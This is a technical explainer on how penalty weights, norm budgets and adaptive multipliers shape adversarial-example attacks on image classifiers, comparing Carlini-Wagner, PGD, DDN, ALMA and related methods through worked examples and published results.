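With a hinge loss, λ determines whether the attack succeeds and κ determines how far past the boundary it goes. With a logistic loss, λ determines both. Too small a λ does not add distortion in the exact hinge solution, but with the logistic loss it increases both distortion and confidence. At λ = 0.1, the margin is −2.6.

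The two losses give the same trade-off curve in this example. A perturbation of length 0.75 brings the margin to zero whichever loss produced it, and the logistic loss produces it at λ = 1.33. The model fixes the curve, and the loss and λ together determine the point on it.

### Squared and unsquared penalties

Leaving the norm unsquared changes how the optimiser responds to λ. The penalty λ‖δ‖ pulls the perturbation back towards zero with a constant strength of λ, however small the perturbation is. In the linear example with a hinge loss, this pull opposes a constant push of 4. If λ is above 4, the solution is the unchanged carrier image. As soon as λ falls below 4, the perturbation grows all the way to the boundary, so its length jumps from 0 to 0.75. No value of λ reliably produces a length of 0.2, because at λ = 4 every length from 0 to 0.75 gives the same total.

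The table shows the length of the perturbation for four combinations of attack loss and penalty. The attack reaches the boundary at 0.75.

| λ | Hinge, squared norm | Logistic, squared norm | Hinge, unsquared norm | Logistic, unsquared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
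| 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.91 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

With an unsquared penalty, the perturbation jumps abruptly in size when the attack loss pushes the image with constant force, as the hinge loss does, because the penalty's pull back toward the original is also constant. With the logistic loss, the perturbation stays at zero until λ falls below 3.8, then grows smoothly because the push weakens as the image moves. A squared penalty makes the hinge solution gradual too, because its pull strengthens with distance.

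Papers are not always clear about whether the penalty uses a squared norm. Carlini and Wagner describe Szegedy and colleagues' original penalty with a squared norm, while Rony and colleagues and Wiyatno and colleagues describe it with an unsquared one. Carlini and Wagner use an unsquared norm when they state the general problem, then square it in their L2 attack. A value of λ from one version cannot be reused in the other.

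### Carlini and Wagner's test of the constant

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of the weight in attacks on real networks. The networks were small, but the attack is still a common reference point. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), a study of a model that rates speech quality, calls it the representative penalised attack.

Carlini and Wagner attacked their MNIST classifier with a hinge loss on the scores and varied the constant c from 0.01 to 100, which corresponds to λ from 100 down to 0.01. The attack rarely succeeded below c = 0.1 (λ above 10). Above c = 1 (λ below 1), it always succeeded but distorted the images more than necessary.

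The attack went from failing to succeeding over a tenfold range of c, whereas a single image in the linear example switches at one value. An average over many images can change gradually even if each image switches at a single value. With a gradient length of 4, an image with a margin of 1 would switch at λ = 8, and one with a margin of 6 at λ = 1.33. The spread on real images is much wider. Rony and colleagues ran the same attack on MNIST and found that the best constant for an image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained to resist attacks often needed a larger constant.

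The linear example doesn't explain the extra distortion above c = 1, because its exact hinge solution stays at 0.75 however low λ goes. Carlini and Wagner attribute the extra distortion to greedy early steps. When c is large, the optimiser at first almost ignores distortion and moves only in the direction that lowers the attack loss fastest, so it ends up with a poorer solution.

In a linear model, following the gradient adds no unnecessary distortion, because the gradient points along the shortest way to the boundary. In a network, the gradient turns as the image changes, so the path can bend and cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original image. The penalty then has to move the image along the boundary toward that point, and a weak penalty does this slowly. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.2% of the displacement along the boundary,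 so removing half of it takes about 350 steps.

Using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds avoids most of this excess distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that for 70% of images, this choice gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest they could find, and for 98% of images, within 30%. Their attack therefore searches for the smallest successful c separately for each image.

### Why cross-entropy had no good fixed constant

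Early attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses and argued that no fixed constant could suit cross-entropy throughout the optimisation.

The target label's score changes almost linearly along a straight line from the carrier image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9 in tests on two datasets. The label's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. The measured average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was 2⁻²⁰ near the carrier image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image.

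With an unsquared penalty, the image moves only if the gradient of the attack loss, multiplied by its weight c, exceeds 1. Moving away from the carrier image would take a c of about a million, while a c of 2 would be enough near the boundary. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the steps become extremely greedy. A squared penalty has no such threshold, but at c = 1 its gradient would first balance that of the attack loss after a movement of about 2⁻²¹, which is practically none.

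The same difficulty appears in the linear example with two labels when the attacker minimises the logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is the untargeted form of cross-entropy. Its push is 0.19 at the carrier image, rises to 2 at the boundary and approaches 4 beyond it. With a squared penalty and λ = 1, an optimiser starting from the carrier image stops at a length of 0.20, before the label changes. At λ = 0.9 it continues to 2.2, almost three times the distance required. No fixed λ makes it settle near 0.75, because the push gets stronger near the boundary, where it should weaken. Rony and colleagues describe the same two problems in real attacks. The loss has no lower limit, so it can overwhelm the penalty, and it changes by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

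Carlini and Wagner's explanation fits this untargeted loss better than the targeted attacks they ran. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, say that untargeted cross-entropy is mostly flat within the correct label's region, but that the targeted form "works fine". This agrees with the formula, in which the push from targeted cross-entropy is proportional to 1 minus the target's probability, so it is strongest at the start, when that probability is lowest. With two labels, targeted cross-entropy is exactly the logistic loss log(1 + e^margin), which gave a gradual trade-off in the linear example.

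Carlini and Wagner's results also suggest that cross-entropy was a much smaller problem than losses built directly on probabilities. The table shows five of the seven losses they tested on MNIST. They picked target labels at random and searched for the best constant for each image. Distortion is the average L2 over successful attacks only.

| Attack loss | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
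| Hinge on the scores | 100% | 3.47 |
| Logistic on the scores | 100% | 3.53 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, stopping at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| Hinge on the probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |

Cross-entropy always succeeded, with about 25% more distortion than the hinge on the scores. The two losses built on probabilities failed on about half the images. The low figure of 3.22 leaves out the 56% of images on which that attack failed, so it doesn't show that the attack was better. The same hinge shape came first when applied to scores but did badly when applied to probabilities, so a flat region after success was evidently not enough to make a good loss. The hinge and logistic losses on the scores were within 2% of each other, as expected from the linear example when the attacker can choose a separate constant for each loss and image.

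A badly shaped loss can also make a model look safer than it is. Defensive distillation made the networks so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy was often too small for 32-bit arithmetic and was rounded to zero. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack then stopped without making progress. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their own loss on the scores.

### A penalty can change the pattern as well as its size

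Lowering λ makes the perturbation longer in the linear example, and in a network it can also change the perturbation's direction. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) optimised an image filter, a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 weights, whose output they add to any picture to make a classifier misread it. They penalised the squared size of the filter weights, which limits the change to the picture only indirectly.

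At λ = 0, the filters had a high success rate and a low PSNR. At λ = 0.1, the success rate was close to zero. Between these values, the same λ did not always give the same result, because the optimisation problem has many local solutions. Warnecke and Rieck call it "practically impossible" to aim for a particular success rate or PSNR, so they ran the optimisation at many values of λ and compared filters with similar PSNRs.

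They also recorded which wrong labels ResNet-50 gave to the filtered pictures. At a PSNR of 20 dB, a typical change of about 25 levels out of 255, the most common were "swing", at 20.1% of successful attacks, and "mountain bike", at 10.4%. At 30 dB, a typical change of about 8 levels, "window screen" alone accounted for 39.1%. The two strengths shared none of their five most common labels, so the filters differed in more than strength.

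## Setting the penalty weight, or replacing it with a fixed limit

Warnecke and Rieck could try many values of λ and keep the filters they wanted, because one filter works on every picture. An attack on single images needs a suitable weight for each image. With the hinge loss and squared penalty of the earlier linear example, the constant c = 1/λ at which the label changes depends on the image's margin and gradient length. An image with twice the margin needs twice the constant, and one with half the gradient length needs four times as much. These differences help explain the very wide range of best constants that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST. They may also explain why models trained to resist attacks often needed a larger constant, because that training makes the scores respond less to small pixel changes.

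A single constant can work on easy images and fail on hard ones. In the same paper, Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 steps with one constant per dataset, the best of seven they tried. On MNIST, 99.4% of untargeted attacks succeeded, but only 31.7% did when the target was the hardest wrong digit for each image. The small number of steps can't fully explain these failures, because their own attack reached 100% on the hardest targets in 100 steps.

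### Searching for the constant

The usual remedy is a binary search, which repeats the whole optimisation with different constants:

1. Start with a small constant, such as 0.01, and run the attack.
2. If it fails, raise the constant, for example tenfold, and run it again until it succeeds. The right constant now lies between the last failure and the first success.
3. Try the midpoint. A success becomes the new upper end of the range, and a failure becomes the new lower end.
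4. After a set number of runs, return the least distorted successful image from any of them.

In the linear example from the previous section, the attack needs a constant of 0.375. A search starting at 0.01 fails at 0.01 and 0.1, then succeeds at 1. It then tries midpoints between failing and successful values, reaching 0.381 on the seventh run, within 2% of the threshold. Carlini and Wagner use a simpler rule in their L0 attack, which limits how many pixels change. They start at 10⁻⁴, double the constant after each failure and give up above 10¹⁰.

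Step 4 matters because the image can move back and forth across the decision boundary, and because a smaller constant does not always give an image closer to the original. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack programs return only the final image, so their benchmark records the best image found while each attack runs.

Searching for the penalty weight takes a lot of computation. To compare attack losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for one image and one target. Many of these iterations were a precaution, since 92% of the time the optimiser came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 iterations. Rony and colleagues used a lighter version, with nine search steps and early stopping, and still needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card.

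### Projected gradient descent within a budget

A budget removes the need for a weight, so projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers the attack loss alone. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and take a small step against it. For an L∞ budget, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
2. Project the perturbation back within the budget. For L∞, a value that has changed by 10/255 under a budget of 8/255 returns to 8/255. For L2, a perturbation of length 4 under a budget of 3 shrinks to three quarters of its size in every value.
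3. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

Projection is easy for these norms, but an attack can also avoid it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) examines methods that move the image part of the way towards a point within the budget, so the image never leaves the budget.

A budget does not penalise distortion below its limit, so nothing pulls the image back towards the carrier image. If the attack loss keeps falling after the label changes, as the logistic loss does, the optimiser can keep adding distortion until it reaches the limit. In the linear example, a budget of 2 would lead to a distortion of 2, although 0.75 is enough to change the label. With a hinge loss, the optimiser stops changing the image once the attack succeeds, but it does not move the image back to the nearest point on the boundary. To reduce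 the distortion further, an attack can add a penalty on distortion within the budget.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* compares a fixed limit with a fixed penalty weight on CIFAR-10. PGD, which uses a fixed limit, made perturbations with roughly the same L2 norm regardless of the model's confidence in the correct label. With a fixed penalty weight, perturbations were larger on images the model classified correctly with confidence, and close to zero on images it already confidently misclassified.

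PGD therefore does not find the smallest successful change. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, point out that it also needs a separate run for each budget. Searching over budgets can turn PGD into a minimum-norm attack, but this requires repeated runs, much like the search for c.

### Adjusting the limit during the run

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the attack that Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines the search for a limit with the attack itself. It keeps a current length, ε, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

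1. Scale the gradient to a set length, so that its original size has no effect, and add this step to the perturbation.
2. If the current image already fools the model, multiply ε by 0.95. If not, multiply it by 1.05.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to a length of exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

At every step, DDN takes the direction of the perturbation from the gradient and sets its length based on the model's prediction. PGD, by contrast, only shortens a perturbation that is too long. At the end, DDN returns the least distorted image that fooled the model.

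Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate. Each pair multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length shrinks by only 0.25%. In the linear example, DDN finds a successful perturbation of length 0.751 by its 29th iteration, and the minimum is 0.75. With the factor of 0.95, ε can also fall from 1 to about 1.5/255 in 100 steps, which is small enough to find a change of one level in one colour value.

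The table compares untargeted attacks from the same paper. The step counts are maximums, because Carlini and Wagner's attack can stop early. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of images.

| Attack | Steps | Mean L2, MNIST | Mean L2, ImageNet | Time for 1,000 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, one constant | 100 | 1.592 | 0.986 | 5 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, four constants | 4 × 25 | 1.738 | 1.581 | 6 minutes |
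| Carlini and Wagner, nine constants | 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 0.362 | 99 minutes |

With only 100 steps, splitting them among four constants gave worse results than using one constant. The full search was slightly better than DDN on MNIST, but on ImageNet DDN found smaller perturbations in 10 minutes than the search did in 35 hours. DDN's developers ran this comparison themselves, although they did tune the short versions of the older attack separately for each dataset.

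### Adjusting the weight during the run

DDN needs a way to set the perturbation's length exactly, which is simple for L2 but not for a measure such as LPIPS. An attack that uses the weighted sum needs only the gradient of the distortion measure, and it can avoid repeated runs by adjusting the weight during the run.

Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players, one changing the image to lower the weighted sum and the other changing the weights. In their primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD), the weights on distortion and attack loss add up to 1. Weight shifts to the attack loss after a failed step and back to distortion after a success. The image is updated using the gradient of a logistic loss, but the weights are updated using the model's predicted class, so a low loss alone does not count as a success. A variant, PDPGD, handles norms whose gradients are awkward or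 useless. For L1, for example, it shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

Augmented Lagrangian methods also update the weight, which they call a multiplier, but according to how far the image is from success. The standard version nearly completes one optimisation, updates the multiplier and starts again from the result. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found that too slow for this purpose. Their attack, ALMA, updates the image and the multiplier together:

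1. Divide the margin by the gap between the model's highest and third-highest scores. The result is negative only if the attack has succeeded, and multiplying every score by 100 does not change it.
2. Put this number into a penalty function that is steep while the attack is failing and nearly flat once it has clearly succeeded. The slope at that point is the proposed new multiplier.
3. Set the multiplier to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the proposed one.
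4. Take a gradient step on the distortion plus the penalty function.
5. If the attack has not yet succeeded and the number from step 1 has stopped improving, make the penalty function steeper.

The averaging in step 3 prevents sudden jumps in the multiplier. On one MNIST image, the multiplier spiked repeatedly without averaging, and the final L2 distortion was 2.13, compared with 1.71 with averaging. This is only one example, but it shows that an adaptive weight can itself cause instability. The advantage is that the same procedure works with L1, L2, SSIM, LPIPS and CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference.

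### Keeping one weight in adversarial training

The case for a separate weight depends on the attacker wanting the smallest successful change. Adversarial training instead aims to make the model resist later attacks, by creating adversarial images during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* argues for using the same weight for every image during adversarial training, because searching for a separate weight for each image would be too slow on large datasets. The search would also produce minimal perturbations, and training on these would prepare a model poorly for attacks that make larger ones. The proposed attack starts λ at a tenth of its final value and raises it on a fixed schedule while reducing the step size. The weak early penalty lets the image move to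 where the loss is high, and the growing penalty then draws it back toward the original.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason. For an attack with a budget, the slope of the best achievable loss against the budget equals λ. Fixing λ therefore fixes how much an attacker could gain from a slightly larger perturbation, so a model trained this way should not fail abruptly just beyond the sizes it has seen. Against attacks absent from training, its average accuracy was 5.9% higher than that of comparable methods on CIFAR-10, and 3.2% higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The methods had similar accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the comparison fairer. The theory may not fully explain the gain, because it covers only attacks with a similar L2 size to those in training, while the tests included artificial fog and snow.

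### When a penalty and a budget are equivalent

A penalty with weight λ selects a point on the trade-off curve by its slope, while a budget selects one by its distortion. If the attack loss and the distortion measure are both convex, each budget corresponds to some λ under mild conditions. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove this in *Position* and add that the right weight is rarely known in advance.

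Even in a convex problem, that λ may also allow other solutions. In the linear example with a hinge loss and an unsquared norm, λ = 4 gave the same total for every length from 0 to 0.75, so the penalty cannot select a single length from that range, whereas a budget of 0.2 would.

In a non-convex problem, there may be no suitable λ at all. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable, x, between 0 and π/2. Treat cos x as the attack loss and sin x as the distortion. With a budget of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. The penalised version minimises

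cos x + λ sin x

The minimum is at π/2 (loss 0, distortion 1) if λ is below 1, and at 0 (loss 1, distortion 0) if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, both ends give a total of 1, while the point that the budget selects gives 1.37, so no value of λ makes that point the minimum.

In general, a weighted sum reaches only the points that a string pulled tight beneath the trade-off curve would touch, so it skips any stretch that bulges above the string. Untargeted cross-entropy produced such a gap in the linear example, where a slightly lower λ moved the optimiser from well short of the boundary to far beyond it. A budget of 0.75 would have stopped it in between. Because the model was linear, the gap came entirely from the attack loss, and a hinge loss would have removed it.

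This helps reconcile two statements in the older papers. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the penalty method is exact only for convex losses, while Carlini and Wagner wrote that some c always gives the same optimum as the original minimum-norm problem. Carlini and Wagner's claim can hold for their hinge loss even in a non-convex network. The loss is zero after success, so if the margin falls steadily enough near the boundary, a large enough c makes the weighted loss from any failure exceed the distortion needed to correct it. The guarantee covers the smallest successful change, but not every point on the trade-off curve. It also assumes a perfect optimiser, and a large c makes real optimisers take greedy steps.

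Varying the budget can trace the whole curve, including the parts that a weighted sum skips, as *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains. But the solution for a single budget is guaranteed only to be *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning no other solution is better on both attack loss and distortion. Another image might have the same attack loss with less distortion. PGD has this problem because its objective doesn't penalize distortion within the budget.

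A budget is also easier to choose. A limit of 8/255 allows the same change in pixel values on every model, while the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of setting half of a network's weights to zero during training. Finding a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs, while a method with an adaptive multiplier can do it in one. However, on the cosine problem, their adaptive multiplier found the right answer only with enough damping to steady the updates.

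### Leading minimum-norm attacks in 2026

Attacks that adjust a weight or a limit during the run do well in recent rankings. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) built teams of attacks that share a fixed number of passes through the model. An automatic procedure gave passes to whichever attack improved the team's results most per pass. The procedure chose the teams using 17 models trained to resist attack, and the paper then tested them on 13 others. The table shows how the largest teams divided 12,000 passes per image.

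| Norm | Most passes | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 8,500 | PDPGD, 3,200; FMN, 300 |
| L1 | APGDmin, 9,000 | PDPGD, 2,700; FMN, 300 |
| L2 | PDGD, 6,100 | ALMA, 3,000; APGDmin, 2,900 |
| L∞ | APGDmin, 7,500 | PDPGD, 3,500; FMN, 1,000 |

σ-zero is a specialised attack for changing as few values as possible. FMN extends DDN's method to other norms. APGDmin, which the paper itself introduces, is a form of PGD that shrinks its limit after a success and expands it otherwise, much as DDN does.

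DDN was a candidate for the L2 team, but the procedure gave it no passes, even though it came first for L2 when Cinà and colleagues ranked attacks individually. The most likely reason is that DDN finds the same perturbations as the other attacks in the team, so including it would add little. Carlini and Wagner's attack was not a candidate.

An attack that searches for the smallest change loses little strength at a fixed budget. The paper compared its teams with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks usually run at one fixed budget. At AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, the 12,000-pass team was at least as strong on all 13 test models and lowered their accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. For L∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, but its average shortfall was 0.2 points.

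## Which kind of change the penalty counts

The best minimum-norm attack depends on the norm because each norm measures the size of a perturbation differently. In the linear example, suppose the picture has five pixel values, and changing each by one unit lowers the margin by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 respectively. The gradient then has length 4, as before, and the margin is again 3. The table gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary under each norm. The last column, *effective support*, is the perturbation's squared L1 norm divided by its squared L2 norm, and it estimates how many pixel values share the change.

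| Norm minimised | Change where gradient is 3 | Change where gradient is 2 | Change where gradient is 1 (three values) | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4 |
| L∞ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.88 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 5 |

Minimising L1 puts the whole change into the value that lowers the margin fastest. Minimising L2 spreads the change in proportion to the gradient. Under L∞, every value moves equally far, because once one value has moved by 0.38, moving the others by the same amount does not increase the norm.

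These patterns arise from how strongly each penalty pulls a changed value back toward its original. The squared L2 penalty barely resists small changes, so altering many values slightly adds little to the penalty. An L1 penalty pulls every changed value back with the same strength, λ, however small the change, so a value moves only if its attack gradient exceeds λ. At λ = 2.5, only the value with gradient 3 would move.

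L0, the number of changed pixels, gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner reduce it by running their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they estimate how much each pixel contributes by multiplying its change by its gradient. They restore the least useful pixel to its original value, freeze it and run the attack again, until the attack fails. On Inception v3, this left an average of 410 changed pixels out of 89,401 when they picked the target label at random. They judged nearly all their L2 images of handwritten digits indistinguishable from the originals, but found the L0 changes noticeable.

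### Why a plain L∞ penalty fails

Carlini and Wagner also tried adding the L∞ norm directly to the attack loss, and gradient descent gave very poor results. The gradient of this penalty acts only on the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the penalty reduces only the first change. The next step may leave the second change as the larger one, and the optimiser can alternate between the two without making progress.

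In the five-value example, moving all five values together lowers the margin by 8 per unit, so the attack should succeed with any λ below 8. At λ = 7, however, the penalty pushes back only on the largest value, with a strength of 7. If that value has a gradient of 1, it moves back with a net strength of 6 while the other four keep moving outwards. The best solution has all five values tied at 0.375, and a penalty that acts on one value at a time works worst when the values are tied.

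Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

They start with τ = 1 and run the optimisation. If every change ends up below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and continue from the image they have. Otherwise they stop. All the large changes now feel the penalty together, which prevents the oscillation. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, without which large negative changes would cost nothing.)

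On Inception v3 with random target labels, the repaired attack always succeeded, with an average largest change of 0.006, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. A repeated version of the fast gradient sign method needed 0.01 and succeeded 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were much closer, at 0.013 and 0.014, and the repeated method did better on the easiest targets. A hard L∞ budget avoids the problem altogether because projection clips each value separately, which is a good reason to use L∞ as a budget rather than a penalty.

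### Capping the largest changes in an L1 attack

L1 attacks rely on a few large changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, published in October 2026, tests how much they need them by running three L1 attacks on each of six standard classifiers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the study fixed the total change at 4 for small CIFAR pictures and 20 for ImageNet photographs, then capped the change to any one value at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 levels out of 255. Without a cap, an attack with a total of 20 can change 20 values by their full range. With a cap of 4/255, it must change at least 1,275 values to use the same total.

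For each combination, the study selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. That cap was never looser than 32/255, and it was 8/255 or tighter in 11 of the 18 combinations. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80% and effective support nearly tripled. The 97% is partly a product of the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%, so the tightness of the caps is the stronger finding. Tightening a cap too far can still weaken an attack. The attack on ResNet-50 that lost about 4 percentage points at 4/255 lost 10.7 at 2/255.

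The cap moved the change to other values, so the smaller peaks were not just the result of using less of the total budget. The study measured the total change in each successful capped image and reran the uncapped attack with exactly that total. On ResNet-50, the median peak was still 117 levels without the cap, compared with 4 with it, and the median effective support was 215 values without the cap and 1,770 with it.

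In the five-value example, capping the change to each value at 0.6 hinders the attacker only slightly. Changing the two most useful values by 0.6 each lowers the margin by 1.8 + 1.2 = 3, which is just enough, and the total change rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A photograph has far more values, so an attack can often find substitutes that are nearly as effective.

Clipping a finished perturbation gives it no chance to use those substitutes. Cutting the single change of 1.0 down to 0.6 leaves a margin of 1.2, so the attack fails. The study compared the two approaches on 4,750 CIFAR-10 pictures with a cap of 16/255:

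| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Optimised under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% |

FMN-L1 probably collapsed because it is a minimum-norm attack, so removing almost any useful part of the change moves its images back across the decision boundary. APGD-L1, a form of projected gradient descent, can use the full budget to go further past the boundary, so some of its images remain adversarial after clipping.

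To optimise under the cap, the study projects the perturbation after every step:

1. Clip each change to the cap and to the valid pixel range. If the total is within the budget, stop there.
2. If it is not, subtract the same amount from the size of every original change, setting any that would fall below zero to zero, and clip again.
3. Search for the amount that makes the total equal the budget.

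For example, suppose the proposed changes are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the cap is 0.6 and the budget is 1.2. Clipping alone gives a total of 1.3, which is over the budget. Subtracting 0.05 from each change before clipping gives 0.6, 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to 1.2. The next gradient step can then increase other values to make up for what the cap removed.

The uncapped attacks were sometimes a weak baseline. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. At the selected cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded 67.25% of the time, which is 106% retention relative to the uncapped attack but only 85% of the best result under any cap. On ResNet-50, a similar gap between a loose cap and no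 cap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 with five runs of each attack instead of one.

Models trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. For two models trained against L∞ attacks, APGD-L1 could not keep 95% of its success under any cap, although another L1 attack could. L∞ training teaches a model to withstand small changes to many values, the kind a cap produces, so only large changes to single values may remain effective.

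### Making the perturbation as smooth as the picture

In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues designed a penalty that, unlike the norms, depends on the original image. It lets the perturbation vary in textured areas and across edges, but keeps it smooth where the image is smooth.

Their method first gives each pair of neighbouring pixels a weight, wᵢⱼ, which is high when the pixels are close together and similar in colour. The penalty is

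μ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖δ̂ᵢ − δ̂ⱼ‖²

where μ sets its strength and δ̂ᵢ is the change at pixel i, divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. Suppose two sky pixels have a weight of 0.9, and a sky pixel and a roof pixel have a weight of 0.01. Leaving that scaling aside, a given difference between their changes costs 90 times as much within the sky as across the edge of the roof. A gradual change over the whole sky costs little, so the attack also needs the ordinary λ‖δ‖² to limit its size.

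Zhang and colleagues did not use this penalty in their final attack. It connects only nearby pixels, so its effect would take many iterations to travel across the picture, each requiring a pass through the classifier. They turned smoothness into a hard constraint instead:

1. Start with a free perturbation, z, set to zero.
2. Smooth z over the whole picture, using the weights from the carrier image. The result is δ.
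3. Add δ to the carrier image and compute λ‖δ‖² plus the attack loss.
4. Smooth the gradient in a corresponding way, use it to update z, and return to step 2.

Every image along the way therefore meets the smoothness constraint. The table shows the average L2 distortion of successful untargeted attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | Inception v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
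| Carlini and Wagner | 2.49 (100%) | 4.91 (99%) | 9.84 (99%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, smoothed | 1.97 (100%) | 3.00 (99%) | 5.99 (98%) |
| L2 PGD | 1.71 (100%) | 1.80 (100%) | 3.63 (100%) |
| L2 PGD, smoothed | 3.36 (97%) | 2.10 (96%) | 4.80 (93%) |

Smoothing lowered the distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. An extra constraint cannot lower the true minimum, because the unconstrained attack could have chosen the same smooth perturbation. The original attack must therefore have stopped well above the minimum, and the much lower distortion of PGD confirms this. Smoothing may have helped the optimiser, but the result does not show that a perturbation can be made smooth without raising the minimum distortion. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed each gradient step in PGD, distortion rose and success fell on all three models.

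Smoothing weakened Carlini and Wagner's attack more clearly on an Inception v3 model trained to resist attacks, where the success rate fell from 95% to 75% with similar distortion. On a comparable MNIST model, however, it rose from 93% to 99%.

To examine visibility, they used a filter that exaggerates local variation in an image. In one photograph, the smoothed perturbation had higher L2 distortion than the original attack's but remained invisible after magnification. This supports the idea that L2 misses something important, but they showed selected examples and did not test viewers, so it does not establish how often people would notice the changes.

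### Weighting changes by visual sensitivity

*IAP*, the 2025 patch attack that viewers rarely detected, uses a penalty that rises where the eye is likely to notice a change. It estimates sensitivity from how much neighbouring pixels vary:

1. At each pixel, compute the standard deviation of nearby values along the horizontal axis and along the vertical axis, averaged over the three colours.
2. Take the smaller of the two. A straight horizontal or vertical edge varies strongly in only one direction, so it still counts as sensitive.
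3. Take the square root, add a small constant to avoid division by zero, and divide 1 by the result.

The penalty averages sensitivity × absolute change over the patch, so it is an L1 norm with a different weight for each pixel. In a textured area with a standard deviation of 0.16 (about 41 levels), the sensitivity is about 2.5. In a nearly flat area with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is about 10, so the same change adds four times as much to the penalty.

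The attack minimises

w₁ · CE(target label) − w₂ · CE(correct label) + w₃ · D

CE is cross-entropy, D is the weighted distance, and w₃ corresponds to λ. The paper reports attacks on Swin Transformer Base, an image classifier, at different values of w₃. LPIPS and SSIM here measure only the patch.

| w₃ | Success rate | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.111 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.110 | 0.944 |
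| 4 | 98.9% | 0.109 | 0.945 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 0.108 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.108 | 0.945 |
| 13 | 99.0% | 0.110 | 0.944 |

Raising the penalty weight w₃ from 0 to 7 made almost no difference: success fell by two images in a thousand and LPIPS by 0.003. Differences this small are weak evidence for the paper's claim of a trade-off that reverses when the weight becomes too large.

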